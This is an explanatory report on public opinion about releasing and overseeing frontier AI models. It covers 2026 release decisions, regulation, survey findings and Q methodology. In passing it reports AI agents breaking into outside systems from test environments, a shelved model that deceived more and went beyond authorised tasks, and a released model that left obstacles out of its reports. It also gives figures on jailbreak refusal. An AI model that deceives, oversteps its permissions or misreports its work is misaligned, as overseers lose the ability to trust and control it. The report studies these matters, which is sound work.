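# Public Viewpoints on Releasing and Overseeing Advanced AI

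## Release decisions, oversight and what counts as a viewpoint

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build them, and each company decides when outsiders may use a new model and on what terms. Evidence of what the public thinks about these decisions comes mostly from opinion surveys. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviewed this research, chiefly for North America and Europe, and found general support for careful management and regulation of AI. People who share that general view may still disagree about whether a particular model should go on sale, who may block it, and who pays if it does harm.

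### What a developer decides

Release means making a model available outside its developer, whether to a few users, to paying customers or to everyone. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run it. Many developers keep the file on their own servers, and customers send requests through an app such as ChatGPT or through an API, which lets other software use the model. The developer can then monitor, refuse or cut off those requests. A developer that publishes the weights gives up that control.

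| Choice | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it internal | The developer's own staff and systems | Change or delete the model |
| Selected users | Partners or testers whom the developer picks | Widen the group or end access |
| Release with safeguards | A wider public, while the developer blocks or monitors some uses | Tighten or loosen the safeguards |
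| General access | Anyone who signs up or pays | Suspend accounts or retire the model |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the file | Publish a newer version, but not recall the old one |

Developers mix these options and often move one model through several of them over a few months. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) traces this practice from the staged release of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to later proposals for "structured access", in which outsiders use a model under set conditions. The paper objects that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote their safety frameworks around whether to deploy or withhold a model, and left out the order and timing of access.

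A model can pose risks even if it is kept internal. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test. Anthropic has reported four cases of its models getting into outside systems from test environments, and Meta has disclosed a testing incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. These incidents began in the companies' own tests, so a rule that covers only releases would not apply to them.

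### Three decisions of 2026

Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of partners, including big technology companies and banks, and added another 150 organisations in early June (Fortune, 2026). The model is unusually good at breaking into computers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that it was the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion. The same skill helps defenders. Landolt and colleagues note that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and repair 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the public could use the model.

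They built a mathematical game around this head start. A laboratory chooses how long defenders have the new model to themselves, and then defenders and attackers race to patch or exploit a set of software flaws. A defender must find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. An attacker only needs to find the flaw and build a working exploit, or work backwards from the shipped patch. Each attack causes a loss of *d* × (1 − *c*), where *d* is the damage on fully exposed machines and *c* is the share of machines that already have the patch. If both sides get the better model at once, the attacker still has fewer steps to complete, so defenders gain nothing and may end up worse off. Defenders do better if they get it first, and the laboratory's own payoff, which subtracts the cost of delay, is also highest when they have such a head start.

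The inputs are rough, though, because the capability figures are estimates the researchers collected from a panel of language models. The payoff also has no separate term for the smaller firms and ordinary users left waiting for access, whose complaint a survey can detect.

GPT-6 Astra reached far more people. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rated the model's cybersecurity capability Critical under its own risk rules, meaning that with the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of the release, trained the model to refuse more requests and added monitoring. On 3 September it opened access to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers and API users to follow within days, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The standard version refuses advanced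 security work such as writing proof-of-concept exploits, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. A small group of testers got those functions first.

Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's test of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly one attempt in twelve still got past Astra's refusals, so OpenAI puts further filters and monitors around the model. The company warned that its checks would sometimes slow or stop lawful work, including defensive security.

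In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because in internal tests the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and tended to go beyond authorised tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and that safety always involves a trade-off (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

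The trade-off came up again within two months. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported, and set stricter default limits on security help. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that some safety results were worse than before. The new model more often left out obstacles when it reported on its work, and in early tests it resisted attempts to bypass its rules less well than GPT-6 Astra had. OpenAI adjusted the refusal limits, said it was investigating the omissions, and went ahead with the release.

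"Safe enough to release" was thus a judgement across several measures, some better and some worse, and a reasonable outsider could have chosen a different threshold. Experts have no settled rule for where to set it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a lack of stable scientific consensus in the field and attributes it to the pace of technical change.

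### Oversight before release, liability after harm

In all three cases the company itself made the decision. Oversight means checks on a developer by someone with the power to inspect, demand changes or block a release. Those powers differ considerably in strength. An inspector who may only read test results, for example, cannot stop the model from going on sale.

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm that a product or action has caused. Suppose a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's network. An overseer would have asked before the release whether the model could do this and whether the safeguards would hold. A court deciding liability would ask afterwards who caused the loss and who owes the hospital money.

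Checks before release can delay a harmless model or approve a dangerous one because they rely on predictions. Making companies pay after harm occurs relies on evidence of what happened, but the payment comes too late to prevent the injury. It may never come if nobody can trace the attack or if the damage exceeds what the company can pay. Some people want both policies, and others want one as a substitute for the other. A survey question about "holding AI companies responsible" could refer to either policy.

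The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. Neither law requires developers to get a licence before releasing a model.

The United States government has relied more on requests. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that tells federal agencies to expand their oversight of advanced AI and asks developers for a month's access to such models before release. An earlier draft specified 90 days, according to *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (Defense One, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials met the largest AI companies in August to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier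 models, but that the government did not publish its rulebook. The public therefore cannot judge whether a release followed the rules.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). Trump signed it with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should:

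- monitor the models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment;
- have an internal team check that these controls work;
- bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess them;
- put an independent committee of the board in charge of overseeing the whole arrangement.

The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding. It creates no new regulatory requirement, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The signatories acknowledge that it may make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology develops, in text quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Basu (2026) summarized the terms as optimism and self-policing in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day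 of accelerating ambition*.

The companies set dates later, at a meeting on 3 December. They agreed to form the internal teams and hire the external auditors by the end of 2026, and to aim for a first board review of compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. If they do this, outsiders will examine controls that the companies have so far largely assessed themselves. Still, none of the four commitments lets an auditor or an official stop a release, or addresses compensation for people harmed by a model.

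Florida has sought a stronger measure through the courts. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* reported that the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June and later asked for an injunction to stop the company from deploying new models without external safety verification. The injunction would impose a check before release, whereas lawsuits usually address harm already done.

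### Opinions, segments and viewpoints

Someone who follows these events may form an opinion on each one, and a pollster can count those opinions separately. An opinion here is one answer to one question, such as "yes, outside experts should test a model before release".

A segment is a set of survey respondents whom an algorithm groups together because they gave similar answers. Its members need not know of each other or think of themselves as a group. A viewpoint is a pattern of linked opinions, including their order of priority, that several people share. The order matters because release decisions involve trading one benefit for another.

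Take two invented respondents, Ana and Ben. Both say yes to safety testing. Asked to rank testing against speed and access, they part company.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Should outside experts test a model before release? | Yes | Yes |
| Matters most | Thorough testing | Equal access for everyone |
| Comes next | Equal access for everyone | Quick release |
| Matters least | Quick release | Thorough testing |

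Ana would probably welcome the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, and she could accept a rule that only chosen testers get its security functions. Ben wants testing as long as the burden is small. He might well object that banks and big technology companies got Mythos Preview while a small software firm had to wait, and he would not think further tests were worth a delay of several months.

If a poll asks only about testing, Ana and Ben give the same answer, and an algorithm that sorts people by that answer alone puts them in the same segment. Questions about delay and access might separate them, but not if both say yes to everything, as people often can when a questionnaire doesn't force trade-offs. Ben's ranking counts as a viewpoint only if other people share it. Researchers who use Q methodology look for shared viewpoints by having people rank the same set of statements and then correlating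 the rankings.

Percentages also don't show which opinions go together. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 70% of respondents want outside testing before every release and 60% want new models open to everyone at once. Then between 30% and 60% of respondents hold both opinions. In general, for shares *p* and *q*, the overlap is between *p* + *q* − 100% (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller share. At the low end, most people want only one of these things. At the high end, everyone who wants open access also wants testing first, and the public looks far less divided. Both cases fit the published totals, so a researcher needs each person's answers to both questions to tell them apart. Even those answers don't show which one a person would give up if they had to choose.

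In their review of surveys, Dreksler and colleagues found general support for regulation, but only low to middling trust in technology companies to govern themselves, and often no great trust in governments either. A person who wants rules and trusts the government to write them could favour a public agency with the power to block releases. Another who wants rules but trusts neither companies nor the government might prefer independent auditors or the courts. Both would be counted as supporting regulation, so a legislator can't infer from that total alone that the public wants an agency. Dreksler and colleagues also warn that answers depend heavily on how the question is framed, who is sampled and when. Their review came out in January 2025, before any of the releases described here.

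## Three answers to whether a powerful model should be released

Dreksler and colleagues published their review of AI surveys before the releases of 2026. Since then, pollsters have questioned Americans while shelved models and escaped agents were in the news. The poll options and the surrounding public debate suggest three broad answers. Some people would let a company release a powerful model once independent experts have checked it. Others would hold the model back or pause the whole industry. A smaller number would let developers decide when to release it.

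Respondents chose these answers from options that pollsters wrote, and the answers have not yet been shown to represent viewpoints. Two people who pick "slow down" may have different reasons.

### What the pollsters asked

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of US adults released on 30 September, has the clearest set of options. Respondents chose among four statements about what US AI companies should do. 30% said companies should "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47% said they should slow down, so at most 23% wanted the current pace or a faster one.

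All four options are about development, meaning building and training models. Release is a later step, and a company can develop models quickly but release them slowly, or the reverse. For example, one company might train a new model every few months but keep each one in-house for a year, while another trains one every two years and publishes the weights the day it finishes. Someone who chose "slow down" might object to both companies or only one. Slower development might have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but a later release date would not have.

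Other polls from the same weeks asked about the pace of AI development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in mid-September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. They were optimistic about scientific advances and concerned about jobs, and most were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported on an October poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 55% called a slowdown a good thing and 13% called it a bad one.

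Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reports a similar figure, but on a different subject. In this January poll of 1,005 registered voters, six in ten felt that the *use* of AI was moving too quickly. Someone who is tired of bank chatbots could agree with that without having any opinion on frontier models.

A few questions do concern release. In a poll of 2,000 adults, reported in *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), the advocacy group Demand Progress asked whether companies should have to "prove their systems are safe before releasing them to the public". The question doesn't specify what counts as proof, who judges it or how long everyone else may have to wait, and people who say yes could disagree about any of these. In the published results, it follows a question about whether AI could soon help people make weapons or blackmail users, to which 63% of adults said yes. If respondents saw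 the questions in that order, they were already thinking about danger when they reached this one.

Support for these options also overlaps. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025 for the Future of Life Institute. The institute has an interest in the result because it campaigns for tighter control of AI, and in 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Respondents rated each approach separately. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until companies prove safety. At least a third must therefore have supported both. Some of them may have wanted a pause now and slow development afterwards. Others may have been willing to accept any restraint on development.

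Quinnipiac's option to stop raises the same difficulty, because the halt ends once somebody can evaluate the systems. A respondent who chooses it is asking for a long halt if they think good tests are years away, but for something close to a check before release if they think a competent laboratory could run those tests next month.

### Release after independent checks

People who want checks first often want the technology too, but they don't want its developer to decide when it is ready. A company that has spent a fortune on a model and sees a rival preparing to launch is under pressure to interpret a doubtful test result favorably. An outside tester has less to lose from a delay. Medicines already need outside approval, so a drug company can't sell a new pill just because its own scientists like the results. Regulation like that for medicines was one of the three most popular approaches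 in the Bryson Gillette survey, along with heavily regulated development and regulation like that for software.

In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% backed independent safety standards for AI developers even if these slow development down, and 9% opposed them. Only 77% chose to stop or slow down, so at least 9% of the sample must want the standards without having picked either of those options. They seem willing to accept delay without wanting it for its own sake. Distrust of the companies may be one reason people want independent standards, as 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI firms. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that majorities of both parties' voters favour mandatory standards.

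People raise the lack of AI rules without being prompted. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 US adults recorded spoken answers between 23 March and 3 April, and researchers transcribed and sorted them. The opening question was how people felt about artificial intelligence. The largest group, 33%, was concerned but mixed. The most common worries were that too few rules govern AI, that jobs will disappear, and that deepfakes and other false material will make it harder to know what is true. A few people said that even the builders of AI don't seem to feel in control of it. Open answers like these are better evidence of what is on people's minds than multiple-choice answers, but they are vaguer. Someone who complains about a lack of regulation may be thinking of deepfakes and not of the next frontier model.

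Wanting more caution before release is also associated with only slightly less support for AI. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 US adults in May 2024 through a commercial panel matched to the census. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications. Each extra point on this precaution scale was associated with 0.22 points more concern about AI but only 0.07 points less support for its further development. Between two people at opposite ends of the scale who are alike on the other traits in the model, the predicted gap in support is about 0.4 points (6 × 0.07) on a seven-point scale.

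That statement also shows the weakness of the checks-first position, because nobody can understand *all* the problems a new model might cause. Taken literally, it would block every release. A workable rule needs a pass mark, but Ziosi and colleagues found no stable scientific consensus to base one on. GPT-6.2 Astra had mixed safety results, and an independent examiner would have faced the same difficult judgement as OpenAI. Without a pass mark, a check can become an indefinite ban or an approval that falsely reassures the public.

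In the January Fox News poll, 63% lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Confidence rose above half mainly among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement (57%), Republican men (55%) and very conservative voters (52%). This suggests that confidence depends partly on who is in office, so people who want a federal check today may trust it less after an election.

Defenders of checks can reply that companies already make these judgements about their own products, using the same imperfect tests. An examiner who can't certify that a model is safe in every respect may still catch a particular fault, such as explaining how to break into a hospital's network. The rule could begin with a short list of such faults and grow as the science improves. The examiner doesn't have to be a government department, since the standards that 86% supported were "independent" ones.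 This is a good reply for dangers that testers know how to look for. Checks offer much less protection against faults that nobody has thought of, and those are the faults that lead some people to want a halt.

### Pause or withhold

A pause can apply to one model or to an entire industry. OpenAI shelved a single model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and carried on with the next. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would halt "advanced" AI development across the industry until a new federal body had set safety rules. It would also ban any "superintelligent" program that could surpass human thinking and resist attempts to shut it down. In a Data for Progress poll of over 1,300 likely voters, more than two-thirds agreed with the proposal, Common Dreams reported. That figure covers the temporary halt and the permanent ban together, so it doesn't show how many people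 would accept one without the other.

People who favor waiting weigh the benefits lost to delay against the risk of catastrophe. Let *B* be the benefit that people miss in each year of delay, *t* the delay in years, *L* the loss from a catastrophe, and *r* the amount by which the delay lowers its chance. Waiting is worthwhile if *r* × *L* is greater than *B* × *t*. Those who think that *L* could include the end of humanity will accept a long delay even for a small *r*. They can add that releasing too early is harder to correct than waiting too long, because a company can still release a delayed model later but can't take back weights that strangers have already downloaded.

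In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. These fears are reasons for different kinds of pause. A developer can help reduce the danger from criminals by limiting who gets the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But keeping the model inside the company may not be enough if the model itself is the danger, so people who fear this have more reason to want training to stop.

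Bryson Gillette asked about two levels of capability. Respondents read a description of "Expert-level AI", which performs as well as skilled humans over a wide range of tasks and works towards complex goals by itself, and later one of "Superhuman AI", which far exceeds the best humans at almost all mental work. The pollsters then sorted people by how they thought each should be developed, and classed 56% as "not bought in" for Expert-level AI and 64% for Superhuman AI. That label covers both people who would never develop the technology and people who would develop it only after someone had confirmed that humans could control it and make it safe. For Superhuman AI, the first group was 30% of all adults, which leaves roughly 34% in the second. The majority "against" is therefore about evenly split between support for a ban and support for a very strict version of checks first.

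The survey also found more caution among people who knew more about what AI can do. Of those with high scores on a quiz about current abilities, 71% were not bought in to Expert-level AI, compared with 45% of those with low scores. Supporters of a pause could cite this as evidence that fear of AI doesn't come from ignorance. But the quiz included questions about AI's ability to deceive humans and avoid being shut down, so people who had read about these dangers would almost automatically score higher. The description of Superhuman AI included the arguments of supporters and critics, but also the fact that many researchers expect it to follow Expert-level AI rapidly, perhaps within weeks. That detail may well have pushed some people towards caution.

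Some people want a slowdown for reasons that no safety test could address. Slingshot Strategies quoted an AI executive's forecast that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, and asked people how it made them feel. In response, 48% expressed fear or firm opposition to AI replacing workers, including 14% who thought AI shouldn't be used for this at all. The forecast was alarming, so the figure partly reflects the prompt. Still, the concern is real for Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who told the Los Angeles Times that his main worry was job losses, including his own. An auditor's report that a self-driving system is extremely safe wouldn't address that worry, and might even lead to him losing his job sooner.

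#### Trust, risk and support for bans in 2023

Support for a slowdown predates the incidents of 2026. In August 2023, Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported a YouGov poll of 1,001 voters in which 72% wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) examines who wanted a slowdown, using the answers of 1,099 US adults to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey from the same summer.

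They measured support for slowing AI down with questions on public campaigns and government regulation, and support for bans with questions on AI smarter than humans, the data centres that could train it, and sentient machines. On a scale from 1 to 7, average support was 4.8 for slowdowns and 4.7 for bans, both between the midpoint and mild agreement. They then estimated how well trust in governments, in companies and in AI itself predicted each kind of support, before and after accounting for people's perception of risk.

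| Predictor | Slowdown, trust only | Slowdown, with risk | Ban, trust only | Ban, with risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in governments | +0.23 | +0.16 | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | not included | +0.49 | not included | +0.59 |

Each number is the change in support, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in the predictor when the other variables in the model are held constant. (A standard deviation measures how far answers typically spread around the average.) Perceived risk was the strongest predictor by a wide margin. Demographic traits and exposure to AI accounted for only 6% to 8% of the variation in support. Adding trust raised this to between 20% and 28%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%. Once perceived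 risk was in the model, trust in companies no longer predicted opposition to bans, possibly because people who trust the companies see less danger.

The result for governments is less clear than the table suggests. Taken alone, the measure of trust in governments had almost no correlation with support for slowdowns (−0.05) or bans (−0.01). The link turns positive only when comparing people with similar trust in companies and in AI. This makes sense because people who trust governments often trust companies too, and the two kinds of trust are linked to support in opposite directions. Two of the three questions in the measure were about whether governments have the *power* to regulate AI. When only the question directly about trust was used, the effect in the full model fell to 0.08.

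Bullock and colleagues note that they could not test cause and effect with these data. A person might support a ban because AI seems dangerous, or might call AI dangerous because they already dislike it and want it stopped. The survey dates from 2023, before any of the models in the previous section existed, and these scores are based on questions about developing AI, not releasing it.

#### The argument from competition

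Opponents of a pause say that it would restrain only those who obey it. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, argued in 2023 that citizens of democracies should prefer his company's success to that of authoritarian governments, and Microsoft's Brad Smith warned that China could race ahead, as Vox reported. President Trump now makes much the same argument. In the comparison of losses above, their objection is that *r* is close to zero, because if Chinese laboratories build the dangerous system anyway, Americans bear the losses from the delay and get no protection.

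Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, gave the Los Angeles Times a moral answer to the claim that a pause is pointless if China continues. She could not see why another country's conduct should stop Americans from being more humane about AI. A more strategic reply is that China can make the same argument about the United States, so the way out is an agreement that both can verify. This is a fair answer, but it changes the proposal. Many supporters want a pause to begin immediately, and one that depends on an agreement with China can't.

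The public seems to accept international competition as a reason to develop advanced AI, but not as the top priority. Bryson Gillette found that 60% thought competing with other countries was a good reason to develop Expert-level AI. In *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), voters had to choose, and eight in ten preferred careful development to manage the risks, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The word "careful" may have favored the first option, since few people would call themselves careless. The drop from 60% to about 20% is still large, even allowing for the different samples and questions.

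### Let developers release at their own pace

Those who would leave the decision to developers argue that waiting can do harm. If a model shortens the search for a treatment by a year, a year's delay harms everyone who falls ill in the meantime. Regulators don't hear from these patients, who don't know they have lost anything, but the victims of a bad release appear on the news, so an official who fears blame will tend to delay too much. They add that developers have a reason to avoid needless delay and know their own models better than any inspector who comes for a month.

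Most people accept the first part of this. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 83% thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop Expert-level AI, and 75% said the same of providing education and healthcare to people regardless of where they live or what they earn. Even among people who scored low on the quiz, the figures were 68% and 61%. But medical progress is a better argument for developing a model than for releasing it to everybody. A developer could give a powerful biology model only to hospitals and research institutes, and patients would still get most of the benefit.

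A separate argument for giving everyone access is that when a developer or an official picks the first users, well-connected organisations tend to be chosen, as the banks and big technology companies were with Mythos Preview. A small firm then has to compete with rivals that have had a better tool for months. Licences and audits could make this worse, because a giant company can hire a department to deal with them and a start-up can't. People who hold this position may distrust AI companies too, but they fear that heavy rules would leave only the largest ones in business.

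*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,519 U.S. adults conducted in October 2025 for the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Given the potential benefits, 35.6% agreed that it would be irresponsible not to create AI, though only 4.9% agreed strongly. Another 33.8% disagreed, and 30.6% took neither side. Fewer people, 26.5%, agreed that creating AI is wrong whatever its benefits, while 49.5% disagreed.

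This evidence supports the case for developers less than it might seem. The statement is about creating AI, and respondents had read a definition that gave self-driving cars, face recognition in photo apps and film recommendations as examples. Someone could think it irresponsible to give up these uses and still want a frontier model tested for a year. Only 26.7% agreed with a stronger statement, that humanity has a moral obligation to take advantage of AI.

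Palm and colleagues came closer to asking who should be free to decide. They asked whether people agreed that Silicon Valley's innovators should have the freedom to progress "while thinking and planning intelligently" for side effects. Each extra point of agreement was associated with 0.17 points less concern about AI and 0.38 points more support for developing it, so people at opposite ends of the scale would differ by about 2.3 points in support. Experience with tools such as ChatGPT was also associated with more support. The survey can't show whether trying AI leads people to like it, as supporters of early access might conclude, or whether people who already like AI are more likely to try it.

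The wording makes the result somewhat hard to interpret. Freedom with intelligent planning sounds appealing, and a cautious person could agree with it by assuming that the planning includes outside tests, just as easily as someone who wants no restrictions. The statement therefore measures sympathy with innovators better than it measures support for letting them release what they like.

In Bryson Gillette's survey, the people "bought in" to Expert-level AI want it developed through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. They make up just under one in ten adults in the report's summary but 17% in its detailed profile, so their number is uncertain. In the profile, they are younger than average and more likely to work in technology, 64% are male, and 40% use AI tools every day. They also think technology companies should decide how AI develops.

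Support for *unrestricted* development comes from an odd mix of groups. It was highest among people who work in AI, at 52%, and stood at 39% among both daily users of AI and people with low quiz scores. An engineer may support free development out of confidence in the safeguards or because a job depends on it, while a person who knows little about AI may not have heard of the risks. That people can give the same answer for such different reasons is a good reason not to call it a viewpoint until someone has looked at what else they believe.

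A developer's freedom includes the freedom to refuse some uses of its model. Slingshot Strategies told respondents that Anthropic had barred the military from using its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and that the government had then blacklisted the company and turned to OpenAI. Respondents across party lines praised the refusal. They were more sceptical about AI in war in general, but when a later question described how AI had helped the military identify over 2,000 targets in Iran, a plurality supported that use. People who like a company's restraint in principle may therefore still approve of a military use of AI when they hear a concrete example.

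One objection is that the people who profit from a release are often not the people it harms. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital, the harm falls on patients who were never the developer's customers and had no say in the model's safeguards. Competition for customers won't protect them, because customers may prefer the model with fewer refusals. The public also seems to have little confidence in the companies' good will, judging by the 74% in the Quinnipiac University Poll.

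Holders of this position answer that companies have other reasons to be careful, since they can lose their reputation and courts can make them pay. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra although no law required it to. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can also tighten the safeguards as soon as a problem appears. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within two months on mixed results, and outsiders had no way to make it wait while they checked that judgement. The strength of the reply therefore depends heavily on whether courts would make a developer pay.

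Open weights are the fullest form of access that supporters argue for. A clinic can run a downloaded model on its own computers without sending patient records elsewhere. Researchers can study the model's inner workings, which they can't do through an app. A business in a poor country still needs computing power, but it doesn't depend on a company in California that could raise its prices or close the account. Some supporters also see published weights as a protection against concentrated power, because no single company or government can then cut off everyone else's access.

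But the option of tightening safeguards later offers no reassurance once the weights are public, because anyone can strip the safeguards from a downloaded copy. Supporters reply that attackers have other tools anyway and that defenders also gain from an open model. The strength of this reply depends on how much the model adds to what attackers already have. It may be quite convincing for a modest model, but it is much weaker for one with the hacking skill of Mythos Preview, because in the game that Landolt and colleagues built, defenders gain nothing when both sides receive the better model on the same day.

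## Finding viewpoints by asking people to rank statements

In Bryson Gillette's survey, unrestricted AI development appealed to many people who work in AI and to many who know little about it. Q methodology can show whether such people agree on anything else, because researchers compare people's whole rankings of statements instead of single answers.

William Stephenson, a British physicist and psychologist, developed the method in the 1930s. Other researchers were using factor analysis, which reduces a large table of correlations to a few underlying patterns, to find traits that tend to occur together. Stephenson used it to find people who rank statements in similar ways. The usual approach can show that people who distrust AI companies also tend to want a slowdown, as Bullock and colleagues found. Stephenson's approach might show that a nurse in Ohio and a retired engineer in Texas rank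 the same concerns first and last.

### How a Q study works

The researcher begins by collecting what people say about the subject, which Q researchers call the concourse. *How to design a Q-sample* recommends combining newspapers, social media, research and interviews to make the concourse as complete as possible. For *A Q Methodological Study on Algorithmic Intimacy, Social Connection, Well-Being*, which looks at how university students relate to chatbots, the researchers wrote 46 preliminary statements from the literature and then interviewed ten students. The 1,087 spoken answers that Slingshot Strategies recorded would be good material for a study of AI release, because the speakers chose their own words.

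Next the researcher cuts the concourse down to a set that a person can sort in one sitting, typically 30 to 60 statements. The set has to cover the subject evenly. If 20 of the 40 statements in a set described the dangers of releasing a model and only two described the benefits, a person who values early access would have very little to put at the top. Each statement should also contain one idea. Someone who wants developers to test their models but not to pay for every harm couldn't sensibly rank the statement "developers should test their models and pay for any harm".

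Participants should be as varied as possible. A study of AI release might include a security researcher, the owner of a small software firm, a hospital manager and a truck driver who expects to lose work to AI. *Pregnant and breastfeeding women’s intention to follow medical advice before antibiotic use*, a health study from Madagascar, gives the usual sizes as 20 to 60 participants and 30 to 80 statements. Q researchers can use far fewer participants than a national poll needs because they don't try to estimate what share of a population holds a view.

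Each participant then sorts the statements into a grid, following a single instruction such as "from most agree to most disagree". Each column normally has a fixed number of places, with few at the ends and many in the middle. A person who agrees with 25 of 40 statements must still choose two for the top column and place several of the others below the middle. A low score therefore means that the statement matters less to this person than the rest do, not necessarily that the person disagrees with it.

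The researcher usually then interviews the person, asking why they put those statements at the top and bottom and what they took them to mean. Without the interview, the researcher has to guess whether someone put "a government agency should be able to block a release" at the bottom because they distrust the government or because they are impatient for the model.

The researcher now correlates the people. If everyone has used the same grid, with scores that average zero, the correlation between two finished sorts is

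*r* = 1 − Σ*d*² / (2 × Σ*x*²)

where *d* is the difference between the scores that the two people gave a statement, and *x* is the score of each place on the grid. Identical sorts have no differences, so *r* is 1. If one sort is the mirror image of the other, every difference is twice the score, and *r* is −1.

Thirty participants form 435 pairs, and each pair has a correlation between its two sorts. Factor analysis reduces these correlations to a few factors. Each factor is in effect an imaginary sort that resembles the real sorts of several people, and a person's loading on a factor is the correlation between their sort and the imaginary one. The first factor calculated is often a compromise that slightly resembles nearly everyone's sort, so the researcher rotates the factors.

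Rotation can be shown on a chart where each factor is an axis and each participant is a point. The researcher turns the axes until they run close to the clusters of points, while the points stay where they are. Most researchers use varimax, which sets the axes automatically so that each loading tends to be either large or near zero. Some turn the axes by hand, for instance to see who else thinks like one particular participant.

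The last step is to interpret the factors. The researcher reads each factor as a complete sort, studies the statements ranked highest and lowest and how the factor differs from the others, goes back to the interviews, and names the viewpoint.

### A worked example

The people and scores in this example are invented. As before, Ana cares most about thorough testing and Ben cares most about equal access. Carla cares most about compensating victims. Each of them sorts nine statements into a grid with one place at −2, two at −1, three at 0, two at +1 and one at +2.

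| Statement | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Outside experts should test a model before its release | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| 2. A government agency should be able to block a release | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 3. A company should release a model as soon as it thinks the model is ready | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| 4. Everyone should get a new model at the same time | +1 | +2 | 0 |
| 5. Anyone should be able to download the weights | −1 | +1 | −1 |
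| 6. A developer should pay for harm even if it was careful | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| 7. Only the person who misuses a model should pay for the harm | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| 8. Companies should publish their safety tests | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9. Developers should have to carry insurance | 0 | −1 | +1 |

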